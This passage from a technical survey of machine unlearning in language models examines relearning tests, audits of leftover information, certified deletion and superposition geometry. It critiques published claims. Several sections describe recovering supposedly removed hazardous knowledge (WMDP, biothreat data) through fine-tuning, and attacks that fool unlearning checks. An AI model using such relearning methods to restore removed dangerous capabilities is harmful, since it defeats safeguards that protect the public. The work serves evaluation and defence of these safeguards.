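The argument depends on T and V being independent. T and V drawn from the original WMDP benchmark wouldn't be independent, since two of its questions are about the purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee and have almost the same wording. Deeb and Roger cut the benchmark's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785.

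It also depends on knowing how well a model could do by guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Retraining on T might teach a model this trick, which would then raise its score on V even though the facts are independent. The best safeguard is to run the same retraining on a control model that was never trained on any of the facts, and measure its score on V. This is easy with invented facts but hard with real ones, because any ordinary language model has already been trained on text about them.

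The test can also miss information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. A low score on V therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, although a high score does prove that information remained.

### The experiment and its correction

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using four sets of multiple-choice questions:

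- Years: events of the 20th century and when they happened.
- MMLU: exam questions, grouped so that the subjects in T and V have little in common.
- WMDP-Deduped: the reduced set of hazardous questions.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. The methods tested were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the facts to be forgotten, combined with normal training on other text) and training on incorrect answers. The strength of each method was set so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material.

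On the first three datasets, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That figure includes lucky guesses, and a model that knew nothing would get 25% right. If the original model gets 60% right, 88% of that is 53%, so about 79% of the accuracy above chance came back. Choosing the longest answer can't explain the result for Years, where every answer is a four-digit number. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years.

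In the first version of the paper, retraining recovered the birthdays as well. After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. They replaced the duplicates and reran the experiment. RMU still failed, with a high recovery rate, but the rate for the other two methods fell below 35%, so fewer than 35% of the answers were right. Blind guessing gets 25%, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so the test recovered almost nothing for those two methods.

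The correction doesn't change the results for the other three datasets, which cover knowledge from pretraining, the main training on vast amounts of text. This is usually the knowledge developers want to remove. The correction also makes the test more credible by showing that it can come out negative. But it casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts shortly before unlearning them and so may make unlearning look easier than it is. So far, the evidence for this comes from only one dataset.

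Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. Another possibility is that a model memorizes each random birthday separately, so the information is still there but retraining on some birthdays doesn't recover the rest. One of their stress tests makes this less likely. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore recover hidden birthdays, at least when later layers hide them.

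The retraining data doesn't have to concern the forgotten subject. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that answered none of the questions on the forgotten subject correctly after unlearning. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset restored the knowledge in most of them. The first term of the inequality is nearly zero here, so the facts must have come from the weights.

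### Claims of thorough forgetting

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, say that their method, KUnBR, achieves "thorough elimination of harmful knowledge". It estimates which layers hold most of the forgotten knowledge, puts those layers back into the original model and runs unlearning on them there, so that other layers can't learn to block the answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, claim only that their method, MCU, resists retraining much better than earlier ones. Both teams used Deeb and Roger's test on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The last column gives the minimum number of bits per question needed to reach the final score, assuming that guessing scores 25%.

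| Method and questions | Tested by | Original | Unlearned | Retrained | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, birthdays | Guo and colleagues | 99.3% | 36.3% | 88.5% | 1.30 |
| KUnBR, birthdays | Guo and colleagues | 99.3% | 36.9% | 43.9% | 0.12 |
| KUnBR, hazardous knowledge | Guo and colleagues | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% | 0.07 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Xiao and colleagues | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 0.29 |
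| MCU with two other techniques, cybersecurity | Xiao and colleagues | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.02 |

KUnBR is a large improvement on RMU, but the claim that it thoroughly eliminates knowledge goes further than the bound allows. Random birthdays are independent of one another, so a score of 43.9% is possible only if the weights still hold information about them. Guo and colleagues' results also conflict with Deeb and Roger's corrected result, and it is unclear why. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models unlearned with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers recovered to 80% and 74% on the birthdays, compared with less than 35% in the corrected experiment. The old dataset with duplicate names could explain the difference, but so could different training settings.

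The MCU result is close to guessing, which could mean either that the information was removed or that it is slow to retrieve. Xiao and colleagues found that most unlearning methods mainly change the few directions in which hidden states vary most, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. MCU moves the change to directions with less variance. According to their analysis, retraining for t steps reverses a share of about 1 − e^(−cσ²t) of the change along a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance would take 100 times as many steps. They also argue that even unlimited retraining couldn't reliably restore these low-variance directions, because the training signals there average out. If so, retraining would be a poor way to look for the information, and its failure wouldn't prove that the weights no longer contain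 it. An earlier defence called RepNoise also seemed to resist retraining until Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of learning rates.

Reisizadeh and colleagues write in their introduction that their method, PARS, achieves "perfect" forgetting on TOFU. PARS trains a model to defeat probes of its hidden states. But the PARS model is the one that scored 13 for single answers in their results, which is half the original score rather than zero. They also report that after retraining on some of the forgotten news, PARS reproduces 61% less of the text word for word than a rival method called SAM, but their table gives scores of 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a reduction of 35%. These scores cover all of the forgotten news, including the part used for retraining, so some of what returned may be newly learned.

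### Recognizing altered pictures

Hsu and colleagues tested the other aim, behaving like a retrained model, by adding slight noise to the forgotten pictures. They define

residual knowledge = P(unlearned model names the right class) / P(retrained model names the right class)

A value above 1 means the unlearned model recognizes altered versions of a forgotten picture more often than a model that never saw the original. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures still showed residual knowledge under changes of size about 0.03, which are too small for a person to notice.

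They compared 11 existing methods. Continuing to train on the remaining pictures left residual knowledge about as high as before unlearning. A method called NTK came close to the retrained model in ordinary accuracy tests, but its residual knowledge stayed above 1. Gradient ascent scored below 1 even without noise because it made the model forget too much. Their own method, which trains the model not to recognize altered versions, stayed near 1 for very small changes and fell below 1 for larger ones.

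This is good evidence that ordinary accuracy tests miss some traces of the data. Part of the 7% may be normal variation, though, because two models retrained from different random starting points would also disagree about some altered pictures. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave open how to define residual knowledge for generated text.

They also call such disagreements "inevitable", which overstates their theorem. The theorem applies to unlearning methods that satisfy a common certificate of similarity to retraining, with parameters ε and δ. The probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most about 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), or about 3 in 100,000 if ε is 1 and δ is one in 100,000. The theorem also assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

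### Leaving the data out

A developer can also filter the training data to keep the model from learning the subject. By the data processing inequality, the weights can't hold more information about a subject than the training data does. However, the model may still learn or infer facts about the subject from text that the filter lets through.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering didn't harm the models' general abilities, and the filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they couldn't compare the answer choices. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore their biothreat knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method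 that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful material.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, where earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. That text contains the missing knowledge, so this result shows how hard the models are to teach, not how much of that knowledge they had before the training. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, and no defence withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning.

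Filtering whole documents can miss short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

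Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much less reassuring number in *DETER*. After they filtered medical documents from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, it needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At 3 or 4 bits per token, those papers supply at most 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes. An unfiltered model of that size could store around 2 billion bits. If only 1% of them concerned medicine, that would still be 50 times as much as the papers could supply. Most of the quick gain therefore probably came from learning the papers' style and vocabulary, or from medical facts that had slipped through the filter. This may also be why the models of O'Brien and colleagues, which were tested on answering questions rather than predicting text, withstood thousands of times as much data.

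Glarou and Jaggi made it harder for the model to catch up by interrupting the main training every 50 steps to train it against some of the removed documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, compared with 150,000 when they applied RMU after filtering. Like the 300 million tokens, this figure measures how hard the model is to teach, because the medical papers contain the knowledge.

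Filtering the training data comes too late for a model that already exists, but its developer can still train a new one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a randomly initialized model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one. By the data processing inequality, the new model can learn about the forgotten subject only what those outputs reveal, whatever the old weights still contain. In the experiments, the new models were much slower to relearn the forgotten abilities than the unlearned models they imitated. The method works only if the outputs don't reveal the forgotten information, even in rare answers, and the TOFU results with 64 sampled answers suggest that they often do.

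## What can be measured and certified about leftover information

Probes and retraining can show that an unlearned model still holds some information it should have lost. A developer who wants to say how much is left, or that nothing is left, has to measure mutual information inside a trained network. This is hard even in principle, because the result can depend on how one rounds the network's numbers.

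### Bits that depend on the rounding

A trained network without built-in randomness always computes the same activation vector from the same input. If the inputs vary continuously, the vector can reflect arbitrarily small differences between them, and its mutual information with the input is usually infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, the vector usually identifies the input exactly. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input, whatever the network has learned.

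This problem undid much of the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, which holds that a good layer keeps what matters for the answer and discards the rest of the input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on 4,096 equally likely inputs. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and calculated the mutual information from the binned values. During training, the layers' information about the input first rose and then slowly fell. They concluded that networks spend most of their training compressing the input, and that this compression is caused by random noise in training and largely explains why networks don't overfit.

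But 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of 12 bits, and Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues pointed out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the layers of such a network hold all 12 bits throughout training. With smaller bins, the measured curves approached that constant value. The measured value fell because training moves the activations for inputs with the same label closer together, so more of them land in the same bin. The binned figure therefore measures clustering, which is a real effect, but someone who could read the activations precisely enough could still tell the inputs apart.

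*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) showed how a single neuron can produce the same curve. The neuron uses tanh, a function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. While its weight is small, the outputs are close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out. When the weight is very large, nearly all outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the binned information falls to about 1 bit. The fall disappeared when Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

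They also found networks that generalized without compressing and networks that compressed without generalizing. Compression still appeared when they trained on all the data at every step, which removes the random jitter. A narrower idea survived, which is that the network loses information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, but it does so while it learns the task rather than in a later phase.

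Adding noise to the network makes the mutual information finite and meaningful, but estimating it takes a lot of computation. For one small network, Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an estimate accurate to within about 10%. They used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead computes the mutual information exactly, for networks that use very low-precision numbers.

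The same problem affects unlearning audits. Whether a text belongs to the set a model should forget depends only on the text. If the activation vector identifies the text, it also determines whether the text is in that set, so the mutual information between activations and set membership is the same in the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never saw the text.

### What N samples can prove

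Even where mutual information is finite, samples can prove only a limited amount of it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples of a pair (X, Y) and returns a number B. The procedure must be reliable, meaning that B is no larger than the true I(X;Y) at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, and again for any distribution,

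B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

with a probability of at least 96%. The formula is in natural units. For 1,000 samples it gives 18.8, or about 27 bits, and for a million samples about 47 bits. A procedure of this kind would need some 90 trillion samples before it could regularly certify 100 bits.

The proof relies on repeats being rare. A thousand draws from 34 million equally likely items contain a repeat only about 1.5% of the time, so they usually look like a thousand draws from a vastly larger set. A cautious procedure has to allow for the smaller set, which has an entropy of only 25 bits. Because mutual information can't exceed entropy, the procedure can't certify more than 25 bits of it. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published theorem implying that MINE, a popular neural estimator, would need far fewer samples.

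The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Experimenters who create the data can avoid it because they already know the entropy. This is why the figures of hundreds of bits per string from the experiments with random strings are credible. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It can produce large values from samples of feasible size, but those values are not guaranteed to be lower or upper bounds.

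### Probes and usable information

A probe gives a lower bound in a simpler way. Let L be the average surprisal of the correct answers under the probe's predictions, measured on fresh examples. No predictor can get below H(Y|Z), the uncertainty that remains for a perfect reader of the vector Z, so

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − L

Suppose Y is a yes/no label with both values equally common, and a probe always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. L is then 0.47 bits, and the vector holds at least 0.53 bits about the label. If the probe does no better than guessing, the bound is zero, and the vector could still hold anywhere from 0 to 1 bit about the label.

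Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this weakness into a definition. They choose a family V of permitted predictors and count only what those predictors can extract:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V achieves when given Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any predictor in V achieves without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If V contains only simple predictors that can read text but not decrypt it, decrypting a message creates usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure.

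Usable information is much easier to estimate than total information. Xu and colleagues prove that when the predictive family V is simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The measured value always depends on the choice of V, though. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information and low usable information. An unlearning method that scrambles activations could produce this combination.

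### An audit in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, try to divide what a model knew into a part that unlearning erased and a part that remains. Their audit works as follows:

1. Feed each text to the original model and to the unlearned one, and record the vector from the last hidden layer of each.
2. Label each text according to whether it belonged to the set to be forgotten.
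3. Train one linear probe on each model's vectors to predict the label, with a penalty whenever the two probes disagree.
4. Subtract the probes' average surprisal from the entropy of the label. The result is the information that both models share, called residual knowledge.
5. Subtract the residual from everything the original model's vectors reveal about the label. The remainder is called unlearned knowledge.

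The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. NPO and SimNPO are methods that train a model to disfavour the answers it is meant to forget. The last column is the sum of the two reported values.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
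| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't affect these values, because a yes/no label has at most 1 bit and the limit is 18 bits even with 50 samples. Sampling error is a bigger concern, because Goel and colleagues don't state how many examples they tested. If a well-calibrated probe's estimate is 0.08 bits, its standard error is about 0.05 bits with 100 test examples and 0.015 with 1,000. The difference between RMU and SimNPO is only 0.06 bits, so it could be noise if the test was small.

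They don't state the balance of the labels either, but the reported values limit what it can be. For RMU on another model, Qwen, the two values add up to 0.93 bits. A label has that much entropy only if the rarer group makes up at least 35% of the examples. TOFU's largest standard forget set is a tenth of the data, which would give only 0.47 bits. If the values are right, the audit must have used a more balanced selection.

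The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. By the audit's definitions, the two parts add up to what the original model's vectors reveal about the label. All five methods started from the same original model, so the sum should be the same in every row. It rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and the paper doesn't explain why. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the figures don't reliably divide a fixed amount of knowledge.

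The residual is also a lower bound on what the unlearned model holds only if the two probes really agree. If the penalty is too weak, a good probe on the original model improves the average and inflates the result. (The version of Fano's inequality printed in the paper is no help here, since for a yes/no label it never gives an error rate above zero.)

The best evidence for the audit is that its control, a model retrained without the forgotten texts, had a residual of only 0.002 bits. This suggests that the probes weren't simply recognizing the authors' names. The residual also correlated more strongly than a standard membership test with the success of attacks that fine-tune the model on harmless examples (0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51).

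A high residual in a well-controlled audit is good evidence that unlearning failed, as Goel and colleagues say. A residual close to zero can't certify that no information is left, because it is only a lower bound. They therefore go too far when they suggest that such a residual is "potentially serving as a robust certificate of unlearning". RMU has the lowest residual in their table, yet in the relearning tests, which used other facts, RMU models recovered most of what they had supposedly forgotten.

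### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator can miss a deletion that really happened. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) retrained 502 image models without chosen pictures, so they knew each deletion was genuine. A membership test based on the models' outputs missed many of the deletions, and some were detected only when the test used more of the models' internal numbers.

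They prove one reason for this. Suppose an evaluator computes d features from a model before and after deletion, then uses a separate linear score for each of n records. Each score should be high when its own record is gone, and at most a fraction ρ as high when any other single record is gone. This requires

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With 256 records and a ρ of 10%, the evaluator needs at least 73 features. With perfectly selective scores (ρ = 0), it needs 256. A second bound shows that when the number of records n is large, the number of features d must grow at least as fast as log n.

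An evaluator needs the right features as well as enough of them. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues took a model that had learned 256 combinations of colour and shape and retrained it repeatedly, leaving out a different combination each time. An evaluator that counted colours and shapes separately in 1,020 outputs couldn't reliably identify any of the deletions, but counting the combinations in the same outputs identified all of them.

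Partial deletion can also look complete. Suppose a request covers records 1 and 2, and the features after deleting both lie midway between those after deleting 1 and 3 and those after deleting 2 and 3. Any linear score for full deletion is then the average of the scores for the two partial deletions, so it can't be high while both of them are low. In a test with 16 records, some score could distinguish full deletion from unrelated deletions for all 120 possible pairs, but no score could do so for any pair once the comparisons included partial deletions. These theorems cover linear scores on shared features, so a more flexible evaluator might do better.

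Luo and colleagues then used the counting test on approximate unlearning methods. A method succeeded on a record if the test detected that record's deletion at least 90% of the time and falsely reported it at most 5% of the time after any other deletion. In the main comparison of 256 combinations, retraining succeeded on all of them and the best approximate method on 17%. According to the abstract, only retraining covers every target, but five of 28 approximate configurations also did so after longer training.

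Other work changes who does the checking or what they examine. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) score each training example by how far the model's behaviour on it has shifted from fitting to merely generalizing. They found that some unlearning methods removed too little and some damaged data they should have kept. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds attacks that fool checks of a model's outputs.

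In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) let the provider do the audit. The provider measures how much less likely the unlearned model is than the original to give each answer, and checks whether this gap separates the data it was asked to remove from the rest. Eight of 11 existing methods passed. For the other three, Tiwary and colleagues trained the model to widen the gap, aiming for answers whose tokens are on average about 400 times less likely than before.

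This audit is experimental and does not prove a limit on how much information remains. A gap shows that the provider has produced a model that behaves differently on the requested data, but earlier tests showed that such a difference can be weak evidence of removal. In the proposed system, the original model still drafts the answers users receive, and software rejects drafts with too large a gap. Because that model still contains the information, passing the audit is not evidence that it was removed.

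### Certified deletion

A certificate replaces measurement with a proof about the procedure. An unlearning method satisfies an (ε, δ) guarantee if, for every set E of possible models,

P(unlearned model in E) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in E) + δ

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Suppose someone has a test that flags 1% of retrained models. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the test flags at most 1.1% of unlearned ones, so it is almost useless for telling them apart. With ε = 1 the figure is 2.7%. With ε = 5 the guarantee permits 100% and protects nobody against this test.

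*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership tests to find the smallest ε that a method could have. This lower bound was very low for certified methods and regularly in the tens or higher for methods without a proof. The audit so far covers only δ = 0, which lets very rare outcomes determine ε. Showing that ε is at least 10 by counting alone takes about 66,000 trials without a false alarm.

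Certificates also restrict how much a developer can delete. The deletion capacity is the largest number of training examples a method can remove while keeping both its guarantee and nearly all of the model's accuracy. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) summarizes the known limits, which Sekhari and colleagues derived for learning problems with a convex loss, one that has no misleading local minima. For n examples and d parameters, one method can delete on the order of

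n√ε / (d log(1/δ))^¼

examples. In some of these problems, no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even with access to all the data that remains.

A simpler route is differential privacy, which adds enough noise in training that no single example changes the outcome much. It can handle on the order of nε/√(d log(e^ε/δ)) deletions. With a million examples (n), 10,000 parameters (d), ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the first formula gives about 52,000 deletions and this one about 2,600, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Huang and Canonne (2023) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for differential privacy in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*. These results don't transfer directly to language models because their loss isn't convex.

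### When the target depends on the past

Certified methods generally need the remaining data or special preparation before training. Many practical methods for language models use only the trained model and the examples to forget, which can be too little information. For example, a model that stores only the largest number it has seen will store 9 after training on either {3, 9} or {7, 9}. If 9 must then be deleted, the model should store 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. The trained model and the deletion request are identical in both cases, so by the data processing inequality, no algorithm can recover the right answer from them alone.

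*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves lower bounds of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. It also derives how much a model must memorize about its training data to handle arbitrary deletion requests. A model built for easy deletion may therefore have to store more about people's data than an ordinary model, even though the technique is meant to protect privacy.

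The order of training can matter even when the data are the same. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) studies linear models with more parameters than data points. Two models train on data sets A and B in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent. Each step pushes a model away from the correct answers in proportion to its current error, so the model with the larger error moves faster.

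The difference between the two models therefore grows exponentially along the directions that the forgotten examples use. If it grows by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that after enough steps the two models' predictions are too far apart for both to match the same retrained model. An algorithm that uses only the current weights and the forgotten examples, and applies the same steps regardless of training history, can't match the retrained model in both cases.

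They looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same four data sets in four different orders, then made it unlearn the safety data, which had taught it to refuse harmful requests. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by only 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on accuracy in school maths also varied by more than 20% between orders.

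The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers gradient ascent on linear models, and Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the remaining data, prepare for deletion during training or come with certificates. It rules out any guarantee that a method it covers will match retraining for every model, regardless of the model's training history.

### What a claim of complete unlearning could rest on

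The best evidence that a model behaves as though it had never seen certain data is a record of how the developer produced the weights. A developer can retrain without the data, or train separate submodels on separate portions from the start and retrain only the submodel that used the deleted data. The new weights then hold no more information about the deleted data than the remaining data reveals, so nobody has to estimate how much is left. An outsider still has to trust the record. Wang, Li and colleagues cite work in which a provider could fake this kind of evidence for approximate unlearning without changing the model.

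A certificate is the next best basis if its assumptions hold for the model and the developer publishes ε and δ. Neither retraining nor a certificate removes a dangerous subject from the model if the remaining data also covers it.

A developer who wants to show that such a subject is gone can make only a bounded claim. The developer would report the decoders and attacks tried, the number of independent questions, and the score of a control model that never learned the subject. Even if a model scores exactly 25%, the chance rate, on 157 four-choice questions, its true accuracy could still be about 32%, which corresponds to at least 0.02 bits per question. Across 10,000 similar facts, the same attack could extract nearly 200 bits, and a better attack might extract more.

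## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in an activation space

The probes in unlearning audits test for information along particular directions in activation space. If every feature has its own direction and all the directions are perpendicular, a layer with d entries can represent at most d features. Researchers report far more features than that, which is possible only if some directions overlap. The number that fit depends on how much overlap is allowed, and published claims often don't state that amount.

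### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. They made up the data, so they knew the features: each was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the network had to squeeze five features x into two numbers h and then recover them:

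h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it kept all five and pointed them at the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates how this overlap distorts the readings. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the reading for the first is 1.31 instead of 1. If only one is active, its neighbours read 0.31, which a negative bias b can cancel. The two far corners have negative readings, which ReLU sets to zero. A network without the ReLU step never used superposition. With 20 features and five dimensions, it kept only the five most important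 features, however rare the features were.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is also easy to misdiagnose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not overlap.

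The opposite mistake is to infer small overlaps from a large number of features. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, argues that the millions of features reported in Claude 3 Sonnet must be nearly perpendicular because they far outnumber its dimensions. When directions outnumber dimensions, some must overlap, but the overlaps don't have to be small, because a million directions could all lie within a narrow cone.

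### A lower bound from coin flips

Let ε be the largest cosine, positive or negative, that any two directions may have. An ε of 0.087 allows angles from 85 to 95 degrees, and an ε of 0.017 allows 89 to 91. A blog post, Longest path search's *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, proves that many directions fit without constructing any of them. It limits only positive cosines, but the same count works for both signs:

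1. Fill each vector with d coin flips, +1 or −1, and divide by √d so that its length is 1.
2. The cosine between two such vectors is the average of d independent values of +1 or −1. The chance that it lies outside ±ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2).
3. N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is less than N² × e^(−dε²/2).
4. If N is at most e^(dε²/4), that expectation is below 1, so some outcome of the coin flips has no bad pairs at all.

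Therefore, at least e^(dε²/4) vectors fit. (Step 2 follows from applying Markov's inequality with λ = ε, since e^(λZ) averages at most e^(λ²/2) for a single flip Z.) With ε at 0.1, the formula guarantees 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. In 768 dimensions it guarantees only six, although at least 768 fit, because the coordinate axes are perpendicular to one another.

Choosing the vectors one at a time gives a better guarantee. Each chosen vector rules out at most a fraction 2e^(−dε²/2) of all sign vectors, so this method yields at least ½e^(dε²/2) vectors. The table shows the larger of this number and the number of axes.

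| Dimensions | 87° to 93° | 85° to 95° | 80° to 100° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 768 | 768 | 53,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 2.9 million | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 12,288 | 10 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁸⁰ |

A few degrees matter more than thousands of dimensions, because the exponent contains ε squared.

Algebraic constructions can fit even more vectors when the tolerance is tight, as readers of the blog post pointed out. One construction labels the d coordinates with the elements of a finite field, a number system with only d numbers, and uses a polynomial's value at each element to set the sign of that coordinate. If d is a power of two, the polynomials ax + bx³ give d² vectors, and a theorem by André Weil shows that every cosine between them is at most 2/√d. Adding a term cx⁵ gives d³ vectors with cosines of at most 4/√d. In 512 dimensions, the polynomials ax + bx³ give 262,144 vectors with cosines below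 0.09.

### An upper bound from the overlaps

The Welch bound works in the other direction. Write the cosines of all N vectors with each other in an N × N table. Because the vectors have only d dimensions, this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and they add up to N. Their squares add up to at least N²/d, which happens when all d are equal, and the squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the entries. The diagonal contributes N, and each of the other N(N − 1) entries contributes at most ε². So

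N²/d ≤ N + N(N − 1)ε²

and if dε² is below 1,

N ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²)

In 100 dimensions, any 101 vectors must include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.01 in absolute value, and an evenly spread set achieves this minimum. Such exact answers are rare. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* determines the best arrangement of d + k vectors in d dimensions when k is 1, 2, 3, 7 or 23, and gives only approximate results for other k.

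The formula sets no limit once dε² reaches 1. In 100 dimensions this happens at a cosine of 0.1, but in 12,288 dimensions it happens at 0.009, which is half a degree from perpendicular. Raising the cosines to a higher even power before adding them up can still give an upper limit. For 768 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the 22nd power gives a limit of about 10²² vectors.

The 262,144 vectors from the polynomials also fit in 768 dimensions, so the true maximum lies between 262,144 and the upper bound. Numerical searches have found much smaller sets. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) spread out 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions until the largest cosine was 0.082. Luisto estimated that between 1,000 and 100,000 vectors are achievable with a largest cosine of about 0.1, which is fewer than the polynomials give.

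The upper bound also shows why the formula needs the tolerance. Elhage and colleagues write that exp(n) almost perpendicular vectors can fit in n dimensions. If exp(n) is taken literally, that is about 10³³³ vectors for n = 768, which exceeds the bound at a tolerance of 0.1. They probably meant only that the number grows exponentially with n. *Math for AI safety* states the result correctly, with ε² in the exponent.

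### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

Many people know this geometry from 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel. In a 2024 lesson, Sanderson generated 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and ran an optimization that nudged them towards being perpendicular. A plot of the resulting angles showed a narrow peak at 90 degrees. The written version, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), states, "All the angles are between 89 and 91."

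That claim exceeds the Welch bound, which allows at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions if every pair must be between 89 and 91 degrees apart. With 10,000 vectors, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.0995 in absolute value, so the angle between them is at most about 84 degrees or at least about 96 degrees.

In practice, the worst pair would probably be much closer than that. Luisto's best result for an easier case, 8,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, had a largest cosine of 0.2455, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees.

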